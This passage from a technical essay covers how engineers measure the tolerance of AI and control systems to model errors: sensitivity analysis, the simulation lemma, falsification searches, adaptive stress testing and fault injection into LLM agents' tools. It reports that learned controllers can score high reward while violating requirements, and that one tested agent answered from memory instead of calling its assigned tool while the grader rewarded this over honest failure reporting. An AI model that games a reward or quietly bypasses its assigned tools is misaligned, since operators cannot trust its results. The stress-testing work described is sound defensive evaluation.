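*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers published from 2012 to 2017 in 19 fields, including engineering, medicine and environmental science. Most of the papers used sensitivity analysis to study a particular model. Of the 280, 34% varied one factor at a time and 41% used a global method, which explores combinations of factors across their whole ranges, as Morris and Sobol analyses do. The other 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis.

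The reviewers use geometry to show how much is missed by varying one input at a time. If three inputs each range from 0 to 1, their combinations fill a cube. Varying one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never the corners, where several assumptions are wrong at once. All the points tested lie within a sphere that just fits inside the cube and takes up about half its volume. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere takes up only 0.25% of the space.

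Varying one input at a time is adequate for a linear model, in which each input has the same effect whatever values the inputs take, so the reviewers also recorded whether each model was linear. Only about 7% clearly were. A 2017 preprint of the review by Saltelli and colleagues lists 57 papers, 20% of the total, that varied one factor at a time in a model that was clearly not linear. In another 125, either the method or the linearity was unclear. Counting those as flawed too raises the share to 65%, the figure people are most likely to quote. The 20% figure is safer, because an unclear description doesn't prove that the analysis was bad.

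The review also recorded only which methods the papers used, and nobody repeated the analyses to see how often a global method would have changed the conclusion. The sample did not represent AI engineering either, although computer science papers did comparatively well, with 21 of the 33 using a global analysis and 9 using a one-at-a-time analysis.

The reviewers suggest several reasons why analysts habitually change only one input at a time. Each input's effect is then easy to interpret. Changing many at once makes a model more likely to crash, although this is useful to a tester because it exposes faults in the model. A global analysis may also produce such a wide range of outcomes that the people who commissioned it would rather not see it.

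### Errors that build up over many steps

The parcel robot's stop is a single event, but many AI systems make a long series of decisions, and a small error in the environment model can affect every one of them.

Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 for every step it works. Designers often give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the total value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Now suppose the environment model leaves out a 1% chance at each step that the machine breaks down permanently. The real value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, so an error of one percentage point in the breakdown probability makes the estimated value about twice the real one.

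The loss depends on how far ahead the designers count rewards. The same 1% chance of breakdown has these effects:

| Discount factor | Value in the model | Real value | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 91% |

A test over ten steps would therefore give little warning of what happens over a thousand.

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, puts a general limit on such losses. It compares the value of one policy, or rule for choosing actions, in the model and in reality. Let εᵣ be the largest error in the predicted reward. For the predicted next state, add up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the real ones, and let εₜ be the largest such sum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference in value is at most

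εᵣ/(1 − γ) + γεₜ/(2(1 − γ)²)

The second term has (1 − γ)² in its denominator, so over long horizons, errors about what happens next can increase the loss much more than errors about rewards. In the example, εₜ is 0.02 because the model's probability is one percentage point too high for "still working" and one point too low for "broken". The formula then gives an upper bound of 99 on the loss, about twice the actual loss.

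Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain the gap. The usual proof adds a fresh error at every step, even for the share of cases in which the model and reality have already parted. A machine that has broken down can't break down again. Their corrected limit is

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − εᵣ)/(1 − γ(1 − εₜ/2))

For the example this gives 49.75, which is exactly the loss. No smaller limit is possible, since the breakdown example reaches it.

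Designers who choose the policy that looks best in a wrong model may miss a better one. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss is at most twice the limit on the model's error in estimating a single policy's value. The factor of two arises because the model may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one.

The calculation also applies to language-model agents if they plan by simulating the results of their actions. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives an error limit for simulators that machine-learning agents use. If each simulated step has an error of at most ε, the distribution of outcomes after H steps is wrong by at most Hε, capped at 1. At 1% per step, the limit is 50% after 50 steps and 100%, the maximum possible error, after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr's reasoning gives somewhat lower figures, 39% and 63%. Predicting the final reward directly avoids this build-up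 of error, but helps only if that prediction is accurate.

To reduce these losses, engineers need to know what causes them. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) separates the error in each step's reward into two parts. Response error is the simulator's mistake about what happens in a given situation. State-displacement error arises because earlier mistakes put the simulation in the wrong situation. For example, a simulator of a delivery fleet might correctly predict how a robot behaves on a low battery but simulate a full battery when the real one is nearly empty, in which case improving the low-battery predictions would not help.

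The lemma is hard to apply in practice because engineers need the real probabilities to calculate εₜ, and if they knew these, they could correct the model. They can estimate the error from records of real operation, but the records cover only what earlier policies did. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma for this case, with one term for the model's error on the recorded behaviour and another for how far the new policy departs from that behaviour. Optimisation tends to increase the second term because it favours actions that nobody has tried.

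### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

The simulation lemma bounds the loss from a small error, but the bound can be so loose that a small error still ruins the system. Control engineers have known an example since 1978, when John Doyle studied linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controllers. These are optimal for a linear system with random noise and a penalty that grows with the square of the deviations. An LQG controller can't measure the full state, so it uses its model to estimate the rest and chooses commands from that estimate.

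Engineers use stability margins to describe the tolerance of such a controller. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the system's response to commands can change before the feedback becomes unstable and small disturbances grow instead of dying out. The phase margin is the equivalent for changes in timing. Doyle showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed minimum margin, because for any margin, however small, there is a system whose optimal controller has a smaller one.

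*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) calculates the margins for a version of Doyle's example. The controller stays stable only if the real response is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the modelled one, so a motor 0.1% stronger than the model predicts would make the system unstable. Optimal controllers that measure the full state have provably good margins, so the weakness comes from relying on the model to estimate what the sensors don't measure.

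Venkataraman and Seiler then tested whether reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a controller by trial and error, would avoid the problem. Their program searched from 30,000 random starting points and found a controller whose score was 8.3% worse than the optimum. This controller tolerated a response between 0.9633 and 1.0109 times the modelled one, still a very narrow range. A lack of training data did not cause the narrow range, because they calculated each controller's expected score exactly instead of estimating it from simulations.

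Training with more random noise makes the margins in Doyle's example even smaller. Noise disturbs the system from outside, whereas a stronger motor changes how the system responds to the controller, so training with noise prepares the controller poorly for a stronger motor. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the commands by a random factor during training, for example between 0.8 and 1.2. As they enlarged this range, the margins widened and performance under nominal conditions worsened. The same happened with a simplified model of a flexible aircraft. Both examples were small and simulated, but they suggest that engineers should vary the particular assumption they are worried about.

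Engineers can check a gain margin in a simulator by scaling the commands up or down until the system becomes unstable. This test varies only one thing at a time, so it has the weakness that the parcel robot example illustrates. The disk margin is stricter because it covers simultaneous changes in gain and timing. In structured singular value analysis, engineers specify several uncertain quantities and calculate how far they can all change together before stability is in doubt. Both this analysis and the disk margin normally require a mathematical model of the system, although engineers can also estimate margins from data.

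Despite Doyle's result, some optimal controllers tolerate large model errors. Others tolerate almost none, so engineers have to calculate the tolerance for their own system. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) shows how to do this for LQG systems. Within that tolerance, the upper bound on the extra cost grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. Researchers are still studying the question for controllers learned from data, and *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) proves a lower bound on the expected gap between these controllers and the optimal one.

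### Different models with the same test score

In machine learning, a test score can also hide how much a system depends on a particular assumption. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave differently elsewhere. The models may differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. The researchers found examples in image recognition, language processing and several medical applications.

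Suppose the parcel robot has two distance sensors, A and B, which agreed in every test. Its software estimates the distance as wA + (1 − w)B, where the weight w is learned in training. Since A and B were always equal, every value of w gets the same score, and the one the robot ends up with is a matter of chance. Then fog makes sensor B read 5 metres too far. A robot with w = 0.9 overestimates the distance by 0.5 metres, and one with w = 0.1 overestimates it by 4.5 metres.

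A sensitivity analysis would reveal a difference between the two robots that more test data of the same kind would not. An engineer can add 5 metres to sensor B's reading and see the difference at once. If the company retrains the software, w may change while the test score stays the same, so the engineer has to repeat the analysis for each new version.

### Variables that nobody included

The results of all these methods depend on the ranges the analyst chooses. The parcel robot's friction had a Sobol index of 0.70 when it ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. If the analyst believes the robot will never meet a wet road and uses 0.6 to 0.8 instead, friction's index falls to 0.22 and the index for reaction time rises from 0.30 to 0.78. The calculation is correct both times, but an engineer with money for one improvement would buy better tyres in the first case and a faster computer in the second. Saltelli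 and colleagues warn that analysts may adjust the ranges until the result looks acceptable, and they ask modellers to explain where each range came from.

The choice of variables matters even more. The stopping-distance formula has no term for the obstacle's speed, because its designers assumed that obstacles stand still. Suppose a cyclist rides towards the robot at 5 metres per second. The robot takes 2.7 seconds to stop, and the cyclist covers 13.4 metres in that time. Together they need 37.3 metres but have only 30, so they collide even though friction and reaction time match their assumed values. As with the hospital robot's glass door, even a million runs would not reveal the problem.

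Analysts can include some structural errors in a sensitivity analysis by treating the form of the model as another input. For example, they could add a switch between a stationary obstacle and a moving one, such as a cyclist, and calculate its sensitivity index like any other. Someone still has to think of the cyclist before the analysis can include it, and the same is true of an automated search for failures.

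## Searching for the smallest change that breaks the system

The parcel robot's designers can use a formula to find the smallest change that causes a collision. Friction and reaction time have different units, so they first divide each change by the width of the range they consider possible, which is 0.4 for friction and 0.6 seconds for reaction time. If only friction changes, the robot hits the obstacle once the coefficient falls from 0.7 to 0.51, a distance of 0.48 on this scale. If only the reaction time changes, it must rise from 0.5 to 0.91 seconds, a distance of 0.68. But a coefficient of 0.56 with a reaction time of 0.64 seconds also causes a collision, at a distance of only √(0.35² + 0.23²) = 0.42.

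Small deviations are usually more common than large ones, so the designers want to know about this combination first. If the controller is a neural network, they have no formula to solve, but they can run it in a simulator and have a program search for conditions in which it fails. This method is called falsification.

### Tolerance as a set

Let δ be a list of values for the parameters of the environment, such as friction and reaction time, and let δ₀ be their nominal values. M^δ is the simulated world with those values, π is the controller, and φ is the requirement. The tolerance of the controller is the largest set Δ for which

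M^δ ∥ π ⊨ φ for every δ in Δ

where ∥ means that the world and the controller run together. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, use this definition for controllers that learn by trial and error. They read it strictly: every possible trajectory, meaning every sequence of states in a run, must meet the requirement. If a controller fails in one run in a million at some δ, it doesn't tolerate that δ.

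For the parcel robot, Δ is the region where the stopping distance is at most 30 metres, and its boundary is easy to draw. For a learned controller, calculating Δ exactly is intractable. Even for a single δ, engineers would have to prove that no starting position or sequence of random disturbances leads to a violation, and a neural network gives them little to base a proof on. They would have to repeat the proof for every other δ, because Δ can have holes or separate pieces. A controller that works at friction values of 0.4 and 0.6 may still fail at 0.5.

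Zhang and colleagues therefore have engineers propose a set of deviations that they believe the controller tolerates. A program then searches the set for a counterexample, which is a deviation the controller does not tolerate. Finding one proves the engineers wrong, but they may still be wrong if the program finds none.

### Turning a requirement into a number

The search program has to compare how close different runs came to failure. It can't do this from pass or fail results alone, so engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. For each run, a statement has a robustness value, which is positive when the run satisfies the statement by some margin and negative when the run violates it.

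The value of "x is below 5" is 5 − x. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two values, because the weaker condition determines whether both hold. "Always" takes the smallest value over the whole period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose a small car must always stay within 0.5 metres of the centre line and always drive below 2 metres per second. A simulator records one run at four moments:

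| Moment | Distance from centre (m) | Margin | Speed (m/s) | Margin | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The robustness value of the run is 0.1, the smallest number in the last column. If the car had drifted 0.6 metres from the centre at the third moment, the value would have been −0.1. Runs with values of 0.1 and 0.3 are both safe, but a search program can use these values to select the first because it is closer to a violation.

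The notation can also express deadlines. For "the car stops within 3 seconds", the program looks for the best moment in those 3 seconds rather than the worst. Zhang and colleagues point out that designers can't directly encode such requirements in a reward, the score that a learning controller is trained to maximise. A controller can therefore get a high reward and still break the requirement.

The choice of units can change the result, because "and" compares metres with metres per second. If an engineer records the distance in centimetres, the position margin at the third moment becomes 10 and the speed margin of 0.2 determines the result. Dividing each margin by its limit makes the result independent of the units.

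### One search inside another

The method in the 2024 paper consists of two searches. The outer search picks a deviation δ and builds a simulator with those parameters. The inner search looks for the worst trajectory in that simulator, for example by varying the starting state, and returns its robustness value. The outer search uses this value and the distance of δ from δ₀ to choose the next deviations, aiming for a negative value at the smallest possible distance.

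Both searches use CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm. It draws a group of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the better ones, and shifts and reshapes the distribution to favour similar candidates. It needs only the candidates' scores, not access to the internals of the simulator or the neural network.

Engineers can do something similar with a single search in existing falsification tools by minimising the sum of the distance and the robustness value. But a large violation can then outweigh a large distance. Suppose one deviation has a distance of 0.2 and a robustness value of −0.01, and another has a distance of 0.4 and a robustness value of −0.5. The sums are 0.19 and −0.1, so the search picks the second, although the first is a smaller change that also breaks the requirement.

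Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with CarRun, a simulated four-wheeled car that must stay between two boundaries and within a speed limit. A turn multiplier, nominally 20, and a speed multiplier, nominally 0.5, determine how strongly the car responds to its controller. Changes to these values represent errors in the steering and the motor. The trained controller keeps the car inside the boundaries at the nominal values, but at other values the car can cross one.

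Robustness values alone can be a poor guide to where the nearest failure lies. Two deviations of CarRun show why:

| Turn multiplier | Speed multiplier | Distance from nominal | Worst robustness value | Similarity to nominal trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.566 | 0.409 | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.900 |
| 15.136 | 0.447 | 0.184 | 0.125 | 0.995 |

The deviations have almost the same distance and robustness value. The last column treats each trajectory as one long list of numbers and gives the cosine of the angle between the worst trajectory under each deviation and the worst under nominal conditions. A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction. The first deviation has already changed the car's behaviour noticeably, so the researchers' heuristic directs the search towards it. They reason that training fits a controller closely to its simulator, so a change in its behaviour is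 an early sign that it is losing control.

This remains a rule of thumb, since a car may also change its path because it is compensating successfully for weaker steering.

### Results on six simulated systems

The researchers compared three methods: a single search with an existing tool, the two-layer search, and the two-layer search with the cosine heuristic. They ran each method three times per system. Each run had a limit of 10,000 simulations, which the two-layer search split into 100 simulations for each of 100 deviations. The table gives the smallest distance at which each method found a violation, so lower is better.

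| System | Single search | Two-layer search | Two-layer search with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car driving in a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The tool for the single search couldn't represent the cruise control's parameters. On the other five systems, the plain two-layer search found a smaller breaking change than the single search, or found one where the single search found none. Adding the heuristic improved the two-layer search's results on four of the six systems and worsened them on the other two. With only three runs per system, a difference as small as that between 0.299 and 0.296 could easily be chance. The lunar lander result is harder to attribute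 to chance, because the single search missed a failure very close to nominal conditions.

The number of violations found is a poor measure of how well such a search works. On the water tank, the plain two-layer search found 54 violations, compared with 300 for the single search, because it runs its simulations near the edge of the safe region, where many deviations are still harmless.

The CarRun results also show that a single distance can't summarise a controller's tolerance. The inner search found no violation at the two deviations described above, whose distances were 0.184 and 0.190, but the outer search found a violation at another deviation with a distance of 0.156. The controller seems to withstand a larger change in one direction than in another.

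This is evidence about AI systems, but all six were fairly small and simulated, with only a few parameters to vary.

### Exact answers for systems with a finite number of states

If a system and its environment have a finite number of states, a program can compute the tolerance completely. Deviations are then extra events instead of changed numbers. *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* (Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two drones. The first drone has to observe a building without meeting the second, which patrols the building clockwise. One controller keeps the first drone mostly at a safe location and lets it out only when the patrolling drone is far away. Another makes it follow two steps behind the patrolling drone. Both controllers work as long as the second drone flies clockwise, but if it turns round, only the first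 controller still avoids a meeting.

For software, Zhang and colleagues, who modelled the Therac-style radiation machine, describe how to find every sequence of events that a system tolerates. They first compute the weakest assumption, which is the largest set of environment behaviours under which the system meets its requirement. They then remove the behaviours that the designers expected, and the remaining set is the tolerance. It may contain infinitely many sequences, so the program groups those that depart from normal behaviour at the same state and with the same event.

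They tried this on two network protocols. The naive protocol assumes a perfect channel. The other, the alternating bit protocol, labels each message 0 or 1 and resends it until an acknowledgement with the same label arrives. The requirement was that each message come out before the next goes in.

The program found 4 groups of tolerated deviations for the naive protocol. For the alternating bit protocol, it found 107 in 1.3 seconds. It could explain 99 of the 107 as lost, duplicated or corrupted messages, which were the faults the researchers had listed for it. The other 8 involved acknowledgements that the receiver had never sent, which a malicious channel might produce. The researchers hadn't known that the protocol could withstand these.

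They had also expected the naive protocol to tolerate nothing. All 4 of its groups involved a changed label, which the requirement didn't mention, so the result showed a gap in the requirement more than a strength of the protocol.

In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) look for sets of transitions (single steps from one state to another) that can be added to the environment while keeping the system safe. They call such a set a safety envelope if adding any other transition would make the system unsafe, and they compute every envelope. A system can have several because two extra transitions may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. If 100 transitions could be added, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, more than 10³⁰, which is too many for the program to try. Instead, it starts with every possible transition and removes those that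 lead to a violation, covering each of the different ways to prevent it.

One of their case studies compares the Therac-25 with an older machine, the Therac-20. Both are safe if the operator follows the expected steps. The Therac-20 also has hardware that blocks the beam until the part that protects the patient is in place. The maker left this hardware out of the Therac-25 because of its cost, so an operator who changes the beam type can fire the beam too early, as in the model described earlier. The analysis shows that the Therac-20 tolerates strictly more deviations from the expected steps, and that a software change much like the earlier redesign makes the two machines equally tolerant.

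The analysis of the faulty Therac-25 took about 5 seconds, while a version without a shortcut for skipping redundant cases had not finished after 5 minutes. In the worst case, the time still grows exponentially with the number of states. The method also assumes that every relevant state is already in the model, so it can find a missing connection between known states but can't add a state nobody thought of.

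These methods suit protocols, user interfaces and the rules around an AI system, but a neural network that steers a car has far too many states for them.

### Searching for the most likely failure

The smallest deviation that causes a failure is sometimes not the most likely one. Another car can almost always cause a collision by swerving at the last moment, so finding such a case teaches engineers little. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. The search requires a model that gives the probability of each disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft.

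A learning program chooses the disturbances and tries to collect as much reward as possible:

- At each step it receives log p, where p is the probability (or probability density) of the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it loses d, a measure of how narrowly it missed a failure.

The logarithms turn a product into a sum. Disturbance probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 give a joint probability of 0.05, and their logarithms add up to −3.0. For 0.1 and 0.2, the joint probability is 0.02 and the sum is −3.9. The program therefore ranks the likelier pair higher. If the bonus is large enough, the program searches for any failure first and then for a more probable one.

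Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the collision-warning system TCAS. The designers of ACAS X computed its advice by optimisation, using a probabilistic model of encounters between aircraft, rather than by training a neural network. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software in compiled form, so the researchers couldn't read or set its internal state. Their program chose only seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the program could return to any moment by replaying them, and the engineers could reproduce each failure exactly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) adds that seeds were also used because the simulator's models of sensors, aircraft and pilots were too complicated to control one by one.

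The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations for each. The program found a near mid-air collision (aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18 encounters. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble, so the 18% is not an estimate of risk. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters, a later version of the collision-avoidance system had a near-collision probability of about 0.017%, a fifth lower than TCAS's.

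The details of the failures were more useful than their number. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot then began climbing from below the other aircraft, and they nearly collided 36 seconds into the encounter. Other failures required an unusually sharp turn combined with a fast descent, or a pilot who first did the opposite of what the system advised. The researchers judged these cases rare in practice and reported their findings to the development team, who could use them to assess the remaining risk.

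An extended version of the method runs the new system and the old one in two simulators with the same seeds. The program gets its bonus when the new system fails and loses the same amount if the old one fails too. This helps engineers find situations where a replacement is worse before they switch to it. They could compare a retrained AI model with its predecessor in the same way.

### What to do with a violation

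Once engineers know what breaks a controller, they can retrain it over a wider range of conditions. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new values for friction, mass, delays and other properties before each training run, and the controller learns to do well on average. It may still fail disastrously in rare conditions unless the penalty for such failures is large. Robust training instead focuses on the worst conditions in the range, which can make the controller overly cautious in all of them.

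Suppose the parcel robot must choose one speed for all roads. To stop within 30 metres even with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a reaction time of 0.9 seconds, it can't exceed 12.2 metres per second, so it will drive 19% slower than its present 15 metres per second on every dry road too. The small simulated controllers that Venkataraman and Seiler trained also lost performance when they gained wider margins. How much performance a large learned controller loses depends on the range of conditions it must handle and on what it can sense. If the robot could detect a wet road, it would need to slow down only there.

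Retraining also gives no guarantee. Both methods work through rewards, and as Zhang and colleagues note, a higher reward doesn't ensure that the controller meets a particular requirement. The retrained controller may handle the violation that the engineers found but fail at a neighbouring one, so they have to repeat the whole search rather than just replay the old failure.

A second option is to redesign the system so that the deviation no longer matters. Zhang, Saluja and colleagues automate part of this work in *Robustification of Behavioral Designs against Environmental Deviations*. Their example is a voting machine from an election fraud in Kentucky. The machine was secure only if every voter confirmed their choice before leaving the booth, but some pressed "vote" and left without confirming. A corrupt official could then enter, press "back" twice and choose another candidate.

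Removing the "back" button would prevent this fraud, but it would also stop honest voters from correcting mistakes. The program therefore searches for a redesign that meets the requirement under the deviation, keeps as many important functions as possible, and costs little to build. Engineers specify the value of each function and the cost of observing or blocking each event, for example by adding an identity scanner to the booth. Meira-Góes and colleagues, who studied the same machine, suggest asking for the voter's password again at the confirmation step.

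Finally, engineers can restrict where the system may operate. They might keep the parcel robot off roads with a friction coefficient below 0.6. It could then keep its speed on dry roads, but it would stay in the depot whenever it rained. Such a rule is useful only if somebody can tell before each trip whether the road meets the condition.

### The simulator's own errors

An obvious objection is that a search inside a simulator inherits the simulator's errors. These can produce both false alarms and missed failures.

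A search for failures favours conditions in which the simulator underestimates the controller's performance, just as a search for good designs favours those whose performance it overestimates. Some of the failures found are therefore likely to be false alarms caused by flaws in the simulator. Checking one failure in the real world takes much less work than repeating the whole search there. For the parcel robot, engineers would prepare a track with a friction coefficient of 0.56, add 0.14 seconds of delay to the computer, and put a soft dummy 30 metres ahead. If the robot stops in time, they have found an error in the simulator rather than the robot.

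Missed failures are more serious. In the ACAS X experiments, the simulated sensors had no noise, and every simulated pilot obeyed each instruction after a fixed delay. The search could vary only the pilots' other actions, so even with more iterations it could not have found an accident like the one over Überlingen, where the collision avoidance system's design also assumed that pilots would obey.

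Varying the parameters answers part of the objection, because the search then covers a family of simulators. If one of them behaves like the real world, the engineers don't need to know in advance which one it is. This works for parameter errors. But if the parcel robot has its left wheels on ice and its right wheels on dry asphalt, it will spin, and no single friction coefficient in the simulator reproduces that.

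The search also depends on what engineers count as a small or likely change. If the parcel robot's designers believed that friction could vary by only 0.2 instead of 0.4, the nearest failure would move to a coefficient of about 0.64 and a reaction time of about 0.81 seconds. Sobol indices also depend on the chosen ranges. Adaptive stress testing has the same weakness, because with a wrong probability model it ranks the wrong failure as most likely.

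The objection is therefore strongest when a search finds nothing. If engineers reproduce a failure on a real track, it is real even if the simulator used to find it was crude. But a search that finds no failures is evidence that the controller works only under the conditions the simulator can represent, and engineers have to measure separately how well those match reality. They can deliberately cause some of the conditions it can't represent in the running system, such as a network card dropping messages or a tool returning stale data.

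## Injecting faults into a running system

One entry in the hypothetical coding agent's list of assumptions requires forcing its search tool to time out, which is an example of fault injection. Such a test runs the real software, including the retries, time limits and error messages that simulators often leave out.

### A fault as an experiment

Chaos engineering is the practice of injecting faults into a whole system of connected services. Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft have adopted it. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) describes it as a cycle of experiments. Engineers first define normal behaviour as a measurement with a threshold, for example that 95% of web requests take less than half a second. They then hypothesise that the system will stay within the threshold during a particular fault. They measure before, during and after the fault to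 see whether the system stays within the threshold and whether it recovers. If the hypothesis is false, they change the system and repeat the experiment.

For the coding agent, normal behaviour might mean completing 90% of its repairs correctly and never deleting code that other programs use. The engineers hypothesise that this behaviour will continue when the search tool times out. To test this, they delay the tool's replies beyond its time limit and change nothing else. If they also slowed the test server, they couldn't tell which fault had caused a bad result.

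Testers limit the damage by giving the agent a copy of the code and credentials that don't reach the live database, and by setting the fault to end automatically after a fixed time. Kikuta and colleagues built a language-model system that plans and runs such experiments. They restrict it to development environments and instruct it to keep each experiment within a minute. Companies that inject faults into a live service expose real users to them, so they need the same precautions as in a gradual release.

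Language-model agents vary from run to run, which makes it harder to compare runs with and without the fault. If the agent normally completes 90% of its repairs and the fault lowers that to 80%, the engineers need about 200 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Rare accidents take more runs to detect. Even if the agent deletes nothing important in 200 runs, the true rate of such deletions could plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

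The comparison also needs a control for the injector, because it sits between the agent and its tools and might slow them down. The engineers can leave it in place for the fault-free runs and have it pass everything through unchanged. They should also check the logs to confirm that the fault occurred, because an agent that never calls the search tool will pass the test even if it would have handled a timeout badly.

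### Kinds of fault

Engineers classify faults by what goes wrong and by how long they last. In a timing fault, the answer comes late or never, while in a content fault, it comes but is wrong or unusable. A permanent fault stays until somebody repairs it, a transient fault disappears by itself, and an intermittent fault comes and goes.

How long a fault lasts determines whether retrying helps. If each call to a tool has an independent 10% chance of failing, three attempts in a row will all fail in only 1 of 1,000 cases on average. If the tool fails because a password has expired, every retry will fail too and waste time. If the tool returns a wrong answer that looks right, the agent has no reason to retry. An agent that handles one of these cases well may therefore do badly in the others.

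### Agents whose tools fail

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) used public bug reports to choose a realistic mix of faults to inject. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and the servers that provide tools. The researchers collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers and had a language model classify them. Two of the researchers independently annotated a sample of 117 threads as a check. About a quarter of all the threads (14,829) described a failure. The researchers used the 13,824 of these with a clear type and duration to set how often the injector would choose each fault.

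| Fault | Class | What the injector does | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Content | Returns an error message instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Content | Replaces about a third of the words | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Timing | Never answers | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Content | Returns the wrong type of data, such as a number instead of text | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | Timing | Waits 30 seconds before answering | 1.5% |
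| Minor mistake | Content | Changes a character in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

The researchers gave 25 tasks to agents built on two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, whose names indicate their size in billions of parameters. Each model ran in three agent frameworks, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. Every combination of task, model and framework ran three times without the injector, three times with an idle injector, and three times with the fault mix, for a total of 1,350 runs. Another language model scored the results out of 10, and a run that didn't finish got 0.

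The idle injector made no statistically significant difference. With faults, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 (60%). The agents still finished 93% of these runs, so an operator who counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. In 55 of the 450 runs with the fault mix, no fault occurred, mostly because the agent called no tool or the injector had chosen an intermittent fault that never triggered. Excluding those runs, the average score fell by 67%.

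The size of the fall is weaker evidence about how the agents handle faults than it seems, because many of the tasks became impossible. A permanent fault affected every tool from the first call until the end of the run, and 91% of the mix was permanent. In about 73% of cases, the injector chose a permanent error message or permanent silence, which left the agent without a single tool result. An agent that scored 0 whenever its tools gave it nothing and its usual 8.08 in every other run would average about 2.2. That is lower than the real agents scored, but it would not show that the agent handled faults badly. The real agents did better partly because they sometimes answered from memory.

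The scoring also penalised honesty. One agent said it couldn't use its map search, offered to try something else, and got 0 on every measure. Another converted units from memory instead of calling the tool it was supposed to use, and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. An operator would probably prefer the first agent's behaviour in most jobs. A fairer test would leave one working way to get the answer, or give credit for reporting that there isn't one.

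The fault mix is biased toward persistent faults, because people rarely open a bug report when a second attempt succeeds. It therefore reflects what people report more than what agents encounter in operation, which is why Iannillo and colleagues call it a stress profile. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about these types.

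The researchers found no clear difference in fault tolerance between the larger and smaller models. They divided each score under faults by the matching fault-free score, and the resulting ratios differed between the models by about −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. The agents kept only about 40% of their fault-free score overall, so with an interval this wide, either model could still have a substantial advantage. The larger model finished 91.1% of the runs with faults and the smaller one finished 95.6%, but about half of that gap existed without faults. Both models come from one family and ran with the same fairly short limit on text, so the result may not hold for other models.

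There was slightly better evidence that the framework matters. Agents in LangChain lost about 4.3 points, and those in the other two frameworks lost 0.8 to 0.9 points more. Only one of these two differences was statistically significant, and only barely. Agents also responded to failures differently depending on the framework. In one framework, which plans several tool calls at a time, agents switched to another tool after 68% of failures. The next tool usually had the same fault, so switching made less sense than it would have if only one tool had broken. Agents in the other two stopped calling tools after almost half of the failures.

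*Iannillo and colleagues* in effect measured tolerance as a ratio, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define it in the same way:

R = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

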